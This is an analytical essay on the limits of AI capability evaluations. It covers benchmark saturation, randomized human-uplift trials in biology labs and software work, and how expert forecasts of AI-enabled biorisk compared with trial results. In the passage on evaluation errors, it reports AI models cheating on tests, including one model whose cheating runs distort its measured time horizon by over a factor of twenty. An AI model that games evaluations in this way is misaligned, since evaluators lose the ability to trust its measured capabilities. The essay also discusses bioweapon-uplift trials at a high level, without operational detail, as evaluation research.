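Even a flawless test stops being useful when every leading model does well on it. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap* that this saturation can set in before scores get close to 100%. They cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. Newer benchmarks were only slightly less often saturated, with a rate of 42.9% for those less than two years old and 54.5% for those more than five years old.

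Saturation ends a test's power to rule out danger, because only a failure can do that. How far a pass counts as evidence of danger depends on how many harmless models also pass. Let p be the chance, before the test, that a model is dangerous, and s the share of harmless models that pass. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is

p / (p + (1 − p)s).

If p, the chance that a model is dangerous before testing, is 10%, a pass raises it to 53% when one harmless model in ten passes, but only to 18% when half of them do. When all harmless models pass, the chance stays at 10%. The tester can then no longer use the test to call a new model safe, and has no new evidence that it is dangerous.

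Hacking tests are now close to this point. GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview's perfect record on AISI's six longest tasks after AISI lifted the token limit on the one task GPT-5.5 had struggled with. Six tasks are too few to show how reliable a model is on long tasks. A model that could solve only 61% of similar tasks would still have a 5% chance of solving all six. The results also don't show how much longer a task the models could complete.

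Commercial testers have reached the same limit. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, published in July 2026, David Slater of the security company Armadin says the company's AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with some additional training and human expertise. By late 2025 the company considered those benchmarks "totally saturated". Armadin sells simulated AI attacks, so it benefits if customers distrust standard tests, but AISI's results suggest the same problem, as does RAND's finding that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information.

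Slater also thinks that testers are "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. Newer tests are designed to get closer. In June, the testing company Irregular released one that checks whether models can run code on someone else's machine, gain higher access rights and reach a restricted network.

### Steady errors and changing ones

An error that stays the same distorts the level of a score but not its trend. If a test made every model's time horizon look twice as long as it is, the measured horizon would still double at the true rate. But a forecast of when it would reach a given length would be early by one doubling time, which is 4.7 months on AISI's February estimate for hacking.

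An error that grows over time distorts a forecast more than a constant one. If measured horizons double every four months, they double three times a year. If a growing error accounts for one of those three doublings, real ability doubles only twice a year, or every six months. Five more doublings would then take 30 months, so a forecaster who expected them in 20 would be ten months too early. The mistake grows with the length of the forecast.

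Contamination tends to build up as people discuss a benchmark's problems and solutions online, then drops when testers switch to a new benchmark. OpenAI wrote that improvements on SWE-bench Verified "increasingly reflect" how much a model was exposed to the benchmark in training, which would make progress look faster than it was.

METR's review of AI-written fixes hints at the same bias. The share of fixes that maintainers approved rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score. But METR considers this weak evidence. With only the leading models included, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects approval rose faster than the automatic score.

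Token limits can instead make progress look too slow. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of its simulated networks, found that performance rises with the logarithm of the computing budget, with no observed plateau, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of completed steps. Going from 2.5 million tokens to 100 million is about 1.6 tenfold increases. In a hypothetical case, a model that gained two steps from each tenfold increase would lose about three steps under the lower limit, while one that gained eight would lose about 13. AISI found that recent models gain the most from larger budgets, and that progress looks faster when budgets are high. Its trend for hacking tasks, which keeps the low limit, is therefore probably too slow.

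Evidence conflicts on whether more capable models cheat more on tests. AISI found no consistent relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and attributes the differences largely to how developers train their models. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an experiment with deliberately impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more. The error that cheating introduces into scores can therefore change sharply from one model to the next. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs.

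| How METR counts runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about 19 months of progress at the recent rate for software. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That conclusion may well be right, but because it relies partly on the trend, METR cannot use it to check whether the trend still holds.

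## Controlled trials with people

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, even though the virologists were answering questions in their own specialties. Luck can't explain o3's score, because each question asks for every true statement in a list of four to ten, and someone who guesses will get at most about 6% of the questions right.

But the test compares o3 with virologists, when what matters is how much further an untrained person who wants to make a pathogen would get with o3 and the internet than with the internet alone. However fair the marking, the score doesn't measure this, because nobody used the model's answers to do anything.

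A controlled trial can test whether AI helps people do a task. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups, set both the same tasks, and give AI to only one group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every other respect, including traits nobody thought to measure, such as patience. If the groups' results then differ by more than chance would produce, AI is the likely reason. Comparing people who choose to use AI with people who don't would give much weaker evidence, because the users may be more able or more motivated to begin with.

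Such trials were rare and small until recently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven leading AI developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial on bioweapons. Anthropic had given groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The trial tested planning on paper and did not show what would happen in a laboratory.

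### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on work. The nonprofit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work, and four in five were undergraduates. An independent statistician assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off.

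Over eight weeks, participants had 39 sessions of four hours each to attempt five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

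The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's summary of the trial gives the rates for individual tasks.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
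| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main result is weak evidence either way, because so few people finished. If two more people with AI had completed the core tasks, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

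Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They assumed that AI's effects on different tasks are related and that some people are better at laboratory work in general, so the results of one task inform the estimate for another. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, they estimated that AI makes success 1.32 times as likely, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Even at the top of that range, only about 15% of novices would finish all three. However, they chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered.

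AI helped most clearly with growing cells. People who had it succeeded about six days sooner on average. More of them also succeeded, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (p = 0.025), but the researchers made this comparison for four tasks. Even if AI made no difference to any of them, four independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value that low about 10% of the time.

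People with AI also got further within each task. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. The count in Active Site's summary is 16 of 17. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same people go on from one step to the next and an early lead carries forward. An analysis of how far each person got put the probability that AI helped at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

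Differences between participants seem to have mattered a good deal. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, only about 2% of the internet group would have managed both. In fact, 6.6% managed both and also succeeded with the cells, which suggests that a few people were good at all three tasks.

An earlier pilot also slightly favoured AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to carry out a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Three of the five who could use both the internet and o1, an older OpenAI model, finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still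 occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

Everyone who failed could try again. The paper reports that four out of five people eventually succeeded with AI and three out of five without it, although its account of the two attempts adds up to only two successes without AI. Experts also helped people who got stuck, so neither total shows what novices can do alone. The observations are more useful than the totals. When the researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that handled video and sound, its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that didn't have one. This problem seemed to go away with o1, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

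### Novices at a computer

AI helped novices far more on written and computer tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which SecureBio and the data company Scale AI had 57 novices work on eight biology-related benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models were much the same as in Active Site's trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later on, Claude Opus 4.

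Novices with AI had an accuracy of just over 17%, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. This is a big improvement, roughly three and a half times, and it was larger on some tests. The paper's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

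| Test | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 |
| ABC-Bench, designing DNA fragments | 0.167 | 0.778 |
| Long-form virology | 0.582 | 0.534 |

On the first of these tests, AI raised novices' scores from roughly the level of guessing to slightly above the virologists' average of 0.22. The long-form test was the only exception among the eight. Participants in both groups had received the scientific paper that the task was based on, so they already had much of the information that AI might have helped them find.

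The design was looser than Active Site's. Ten participants without scientific backgrounds did most of the written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it in a fixed order. This lets each person serve as their own comparison, but it isn't random assignment. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one task each and were randomly assigned to a group. The benefit on the written tests therefore comes from very few people, though they answered many questions. An effect this size is unlikely to come from the alternation alone.

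Models working alone often did better than people using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 0.492, while novices with AI scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the best model scored 0.605 and novices with AI scored 0.422. Much of the models' ability therefore did not carry over into the answers people submitted. Most participants (83%) tried to check what the models told them, but novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

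People with AI clearly beat the models on only one test, Humanity's Last Exam, where they scored 0.278 and the best model scored 0.211. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on open-ended questions. Another possible explanation is that a few participants found questions from this exam posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop using it early.

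### Why the two trials disagree

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the two trials and infers that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This is probably partly right, but the trials also differ in several other ways.

Chance is one possible explanation for the difference between the two results. If the internet group gets 5% of answers right, the odds ratio's interval of 2.63 to 6.87 corresponds to making a right answer 2.4 to 5.3 times as likely. Active Site's range for a typical laboratory task ends at 2.62, so the two ranges overlap slightly. Low power could explain why the laboratory trial found nothing significant, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference in effect size.

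Another factor is how hard the tasks were for people without AI. At growing cells, 55% of them succeeded, so AI could multiply the success rate by at most 1.8, whereas a success rate of 5% could rise twentyfold. Comparing odds instead of rates allows for this better, but AI multiplied the odds of success at growing cells by 1.8, still well short of 4.16. By contrast, assembling DNA and producing the virus were so hard for novices that help with some of the steps seldom enabled anyone to finish.

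Physical skill is another factor. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the physical work done. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the need for tacit knowledge is a lower barrier than biosecurity experts tend to assume. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They point out that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students enter an annual competition to engineer living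 organisms. But most of those people had teachers. Active Site's novices worked without one, and around 94% of them did not finish in eight weeks. Still, more than half of the internet group grew cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor.

Another explanation, which casts more doubt on the benchmarks, is that the models' advice was often wrong. To assemble DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces and a method of joining them, all of which they could do at a computer. Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so it looked as though the others had failed at the lab work.

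Rodriguez and colleagues reexamined the participants' notebooks and found that many of these people had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and a suitable method in their final attempt. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41% (12 out of 29), rather than 21% (12 out of 56). If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. But it suggests that correct advice on one written problem could have considerably changed the result for that task.

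The models outscored virologists but still got this wrong, perhaps partly because novices, unlike the experts who wrote the test, left important details out of their prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models performed much worse on poorly written prompts than 2026 models do.

In Active Site's trial, total AI use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an easy way to ask whether something looks right. People who used AI more or uploaded more images were not clearly more successful at growing cells. The four hours of training before the trial may not have been enough, but more use of the same kind apparently would not have helped much either.

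The 1.4-fold estimate from 2025 is a poor guide to how much a 2026 model would help, because newer models give better advice and people are getting used to working with them. The part of the gap due to physical skill will probably close more slowly, unless AI learns to teach by demonstration or robots take over the physical work.

### Should the trials test experts instead?

A common objection to these trials is that novices are the wrong people to study. People with training know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so a new model should help them before it helps novices. By the time a trial detects a benefit for novices, experts may have had one for a year or more. Past cases give the objection some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators attributed the anthrax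 letters of 2001 to a scientist at an army laboratory.

One reply is that there are far more novices. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, the United States would have about 300 such people, but its roughly 200,000 biologists with doctorates would include only 0.2 on average. If successful attempts by either group would do equal harm, novices are the greater danger unless an expert is more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed. An expert's advantage could be that large if a novice's chance is close to zero. The calculation also assumes that willingness to kill is unrelated to training, but a group that wants a weapon can recruit trained people.

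Another reply is that a trial's relevance depends on which threshold it is for. Active Site's participants are a reasonable stand-in for the people Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is about, but a trial with undergraduates provides very little evidence about CB-2, which concerns novel weapons.

The few trials with experts have all been written exercises. OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, which the Future of Life Institute did not count, included 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the experts gained more than the students, as the objection predicts.

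Anthropic ran two trials on Claude Mythos Preview, which it released in spring 2026. The participants were biologists with doctorates but no expertise in weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's report. In one trial, they wrote a virology protocol. People with only the internet averaged 0.37 out of 1, and people with Mythos Preview averaged 0.64. *Section 2*, another page of the notes, reports that the protocols written with Mythos Preview still had 4.3 critical failures on average, and that nobody produced a complete one. In the other trial, participants planned a catastrophic scenario. Graders judged no plan to be both much improved by the model's help and likely to work.

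These trials allow a rough comparison with the benchmark. Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 0.483 for Claude Opus 4.6. The trial results followed the same order, with people who used Opus 4.6 making more critical errors (6.6 on average) than people who used Mythos Preview. But people who used the older Opus 4.5 averaged only 5.6, fewer than those who used Opus 4.6. The groups were small, so this difference may well be noise, but it means that the trial can't confirm the test's ranking of any two similar models.

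Anthropic has since become more worried about skilled users. It wrote in its report on Claude Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced actors, and that the decision to keep it below CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models. MCNAIR, which reviewed the similar decision on Mythos 5.1, urged Anthropic to run larger tests with people.

A good trial with experts would be hard to arrange. They are scarce, and they differ from one another far more than novices do. A postdoctoral researcher and a professor with twenty years in the field are both experts, but comparing one with the other would reveal little about AI. One solution is for each expert to do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, with half of them using AI first. Differences between people then largely cancel out. If a person's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of ρ,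 then n people who do both tasks give as precise an estimate as

2n/(1 − ρ)

people split into two groups. With a correlation of 0.6, 30 experts would do the work of 150. The difficulty is that people may remember in the second task what AI taught them in the first, which would make its benefit look smaller.

### Programmers with and without AI

Manual skill matters much less in AI research, which is mostly done at a computer. If trials there also found little benefit from models with high scores, manual skill could not explain it. METR ran such a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. After a developer described a task, METR decided at random whether AI was allowed for it, so each developer worked under both conditions.

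Tasks took 19% longer with AI. One plausible reason is that people spent time cleaning up the AI's code. METR later reviewed similar code submitted by an agent and found that none of the submissions was usable as it stood.

METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 others. In a February update, METR (2026) reports the results as percentage changes in the time a task takes, so "a speedup of -18%" means that tasks took 18% less time with AI.

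| Experiment | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new data unreliable, and both of the later intervals include zero, so the apparent shift within a year from AI slowing these developers down to speeding them up is uncertain. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

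Random assignment can't correct for the tasks that developers hold back, because it balances only the tasks they submit. Suppose AI cuts the time needed by 50% on a quarter of tasks and by 10% on the rest. The average saving over tasks of equal length is 20%. If developers hold back all the tasks where AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of 10%, however many tasks it includes. METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. The recorded times also contained errors, because developers often worked on something else while they waited for an AI agent.

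A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), put the speedup at 6% over the whole sample but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the tasks developers withheld were more extreme examples of the same kind, the benefit on those was presumably even larger.

Others have tried to estimate the effect without a trial. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure in several economic models and concluded that AI coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful when AI writes most of the code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

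An 18% saving in time makes a developer about 1.2 times as productive on the task, and a 38% saving, the most favourable end of METR's interval, about 1.6 times. Kwa's figure is higher, but it concerns later models and people who build AI for a living. There was also no control group, so Anthropic's researchers may have produced more code partly for other reasons.

### Trials take longer than models last

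Developers launched four new leading models during the eight weeks of Active Site's trial. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about eight months after the first participants started work. A company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so a trial like this can't help it decide whether to release the model.

One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR, proposes running trials separately from model releases, perhaps every six months, to check whether the quicker tests are still reliable. The cost isn't prohibitive, since Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for creating the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Staff are harder to find, as the trial took a team of four more than a year. A benchmark is much cheaper to rerun on a new model, but models may surpass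 the experts on it within months.

Trials would also need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate. Researchers could instead make the tasks easier or give people longer, so that more of them finish. This would make an effect easier to detect, but it would also make the trial less like the threat it is meant to represent.

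Active Site tested one generation of models, and participants switched freely between them, so the result can't be matched to any particular benchmark score. If a repeat of the trial with stronger models found a larger benefit, researchers could begin to estimate how much real help goes with a given rise in the score. With one trial, they can't tell whether help rises steeply with the score, rises slowly, or stays flat up to some score and then rises steeply.

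Even a large, recent trial could underestimate the danger, because it measures what participants get from a model within a few weeks. Over a longer period, users may become more skilled, and other companies may build tools that make the model easier to use. Trials may also overstate the danger. Active Site's participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to set up, and they didn't have to obtain materials or complete a whole project.

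The co-author's proposal also depends on being able to reverse a release. If a trial finds that a model hosted on a company's own servers is more helpful than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards, though it will have accepted a few months of higher risk. With an open-weight model, people will have downloaded copies by then, and the developer cannot recall them.

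## Expert forecasts compared with trial results

Trials with people are rare, so most judgements about what a benchmark score means in practice are guesses. A few researchers have collected such guesses from biologists, programmers and skilled forecasters, and later events have shown how accurate some of the guesses were.

### A score that came years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters", people who have done well in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME.

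The institute asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute then asked how that estimate would change for each of 13 things AI might be able to do by early 2026. If AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

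The median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that a follow-up study found AI had already matched them. OpenAI's o3 reached that level by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The respondents did not know that SecureBio was already running the test.

TIME read too much into the survey when it wrote that human-caused pandemics could be five times as likely as a year earlier. Someone who expects a score after 2030 and sees it by early 2026 learns that AI is improving much faster than they thought, so they will also expect stronger models by 2028. Part of the jump to 1.5% may come from those stronger models rather than from what a model with that score can do.

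The two medians are also consistent only if the respondents thought AI was unlikely to reach the score by early 2026. The overall risk of 0.3% is an average of the risk if AI reaches the score by then and the risk if it doesn't, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If the risk is 1.5% when AI reaches the score, the probability of reaching it can be at most 20%, even if there is no risk otherwise.

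The experts seem to have inferred a lot from the written test. When the institute asked them to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. They considered this about as dangerous as the test score, though one would expect it to be far more alarming. They also thought that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would together bring the risk in the influenza scenario back down to 0.4%.

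### Predicting how the novices would do

Forecasts about Active Site's laboratory trial could be checked against its results within months. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results were in. They asked what share of novices in the AI group and in the internet group would complete all three core tasks. The last column of the table shows the forecast for the AI group divided by the forecast for the internet group.

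| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median virology expert | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median forecast for the AI group was about five times too high, and the virologists' was nearly eight times too high. The trial's small size does not explain these errors. If the true completion rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer people finishing out of 77 would have been about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would still have been only 0.4%. The forecasters clearly overestimated what novices could do with AI, but the evidence that they overestimated the internet group is weaker. If that group's true rate had been 12%, there would have been about a 9% chance of five or fewer people finishing out of 76.

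Parry and colleagues found that superforecasters made the most accurate predictions and virologists the least accurate. I would not conclude much from this, because the differences between the groups' forecasts were not statistically significant.

Because the result was so low, the group with the lowest forecast was bound to look best, whether it was skilled or just generally pessimistic. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a larger comparison, found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions from 2022 that had resolved by mid-2025.

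The virologists also came closest on how much AI would multiply the chance of success. Their two median forecasts imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, almost exactly what Hong and colleagues later estimated by pooling all the tasks. The virologists' main error was expecting about a third of novices to succeed without AI. They may have been thinking of the beginners they usually see, who have a teacher.

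### From novices to outbreaks

Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, counting laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the trial results. Most people had been badly wrong about the novices, but their estimates of the danger changed only a little. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

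The experts would have reacted more to a trial showing a large benefit from AI. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat with newer models, in which 25% of people with AI finished, compared with 5% of those without it. This result raised their median risk estimate from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, the median was 1.3%.

These answers are about what we would get if a third of the risk rose in proportion to novices' success and the rest stayed the same. A fivefold rise in success would then take the total from 0.3% to 0.7%, and a tenfold rise would take it to 1.2%. Much of the risk plausibly would not change, since the risk from accidents and trained attackers doesn't depend on what novices can do.

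The later survey's answers show that experts in the 2025 survey overestimated the danger implied by a test score. In 2025, they associated matching the virologists' score with a risk of 1.5%. In the later survey, that level of risk corresponds to a trial in which more than half of novices succeed. When people used models that had reached the score, about one in twenty succeeded. The comparison is rough because the two surveys defined the outbreak slightly differently and did not ask the same set of people.

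There is also little sign that estimates rose once AI reached the score. Parry and colleagues ran their first survey months after o3's result, and the median was still 0.3%. Developers had added safeguards by then, which could partly explain why the median was no higher. The Forecasting Research Institute told TIME that it planned to question the 2025 respondents again, which would be a better check.

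After learning the results, forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models give more accurate advice, so these forecasts may be too low. After overestimating AI the first time, the forecasters may now be giving too much weight to a result from old models.

### Programmers judging their own speed

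People also misjudged AI's effect on work they knew well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, collected forecasts for METR's trial with 16 programmers. The table converts these forecasts into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
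| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Trial result | 119 |

The outside experts had detailed information about the study and a financial incentive to be accurate. METR offered each of them $50, minus a penalty that grew with the square of the error in their predicted ratio of time without AI to time with it. The economists' forecast implies a ratio of 1.64. The actual ratio in the trial was 0.84, so an expert who gave the economists' forecast would have earned about $18.

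The estimate the developers made afterwards is more troubling than any of the forecasts, because they had just done the work and had recorded their own times. But each developer did a given task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. The novices in Active Site's trial, by contrast, came to see AI as less helpful over the eight weeks, perhaps because a failed experiment is hard to overlook.

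METR (2025) was much more confident that people are bad at estimating AI's effect on their speed than that AI slows developers down. Later data support this judgment. By late 2025, AI seemed to be saving the returning developers time, so the experts may have predicted the benefit too early. METR (2026) still warned that developers' own reports of very high speedups can be quite unreliable.

The easiest way for a company to find out how much AI speeds up its researchers is to ask them, but they have to imagine how they would have done without it. This difficulty matters for any threshold on automated AI research. Specialists who rate a model's help with weapons scenarios face a similar difficulty.

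### Is there a pattern?

AI models reached the virology score earlier than forecasters predicted, and forecasters expected too much from the models that had reached it. They may have made both errors because they assumed that AI would need the practical skill of a person with the same score. A person who answers like a virologist has usually spent years in a laboratory. Someone who assumes the same of AI would expect models to take a long time to reach the score and to have a great deal of practical ability once they did.

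Forecasting a benchmark score too late makthe predicted date of danger too late, while underestimating the delay between the score and practical ability makes it too early. These errors can cancel out. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to reach a score in 2031 and become dangerous immediately afterwards. If AI reaches the score in 2025 but takes six more years to develop the practical ability, the forecaster will have the right date of danger but will have been wrong about both the score and the delay.

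Two trials are too few to show that people generally overestimate how much AI helps. Dozens of people did so in each trial, but they were all predicting the same result, so their errors are not independent evidence. If overestimates and underestimates were equally common, both trials would produce overestimates a quarter of the time. Both trials also used models from the first eight months of 2025, in settings where AI had particular handicaps. One involved physical work, and the other involved large projects that the developers already knew well. A forecaster who expected a large benefit in the on-screen biology trial by Zhang and colleagues would have been right.

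The evidence that people expect AI to reach benchmark scores later than it does is also mixed. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). But Epoch AI found that the median forecast for 2025 was mostly right on five benchmarks related to AI research. Those forecasters were largely people close to the AI field, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030, and they were predicting only a year ahead. Biologists predicting several years of AI progress had a much harder task. Their forecasts may have been late more because they were unfamiliar with AI than because of a general human tendency.

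### What surveys cannot show

No one can check the outbreak estimates against trial results, as was done with the other forecasts. The chance of ten years without such an outbreak is 97% if the risk is 0.3% a year, and 86% if it is 1.5%. Ten years without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure, and it would take about 250 such years to favour it by twenty to one. Accuracy in forecasting the trial is also little help in judging the outbreak estimates. The 15 people who predicted the trial best had a median outbreak estimate of 0.18%, not far from everyone else's, and their individual estimates also varied widely.

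The median doesn't show how widely the respondents disagreed. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results. Some of the narrowing may come from respondents moving towards the group, which wouldn't in itself make their forecasts more accurate.

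The experts who responded may also be unrepresentative. According to the essay *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, the institute invited about 1,500 experts to its 2025 survey and only 46 (3%) completed it. The invitation listed a time commitment of 5 to 15 hours. People who already worry about AI and pandemics are probably more willing to give up that much time, so the survey may overstate how worried biologists are in general.

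Asking simpler questions helps somewhat. METR (2026) calls surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, cheap to run but weak when they ask complicated quantitative questions. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* divides an attack into stages and estimates the risk with a six-parameter model, drawing on past cases, interviews and a forecasting survey. Trials can provide numbers for some stages, such as how often novices succeed in a laboratory. Estimating how many people would attempt an attack would still require judgement, even with a better benchmark.

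## Tests on real projects and simulated networks

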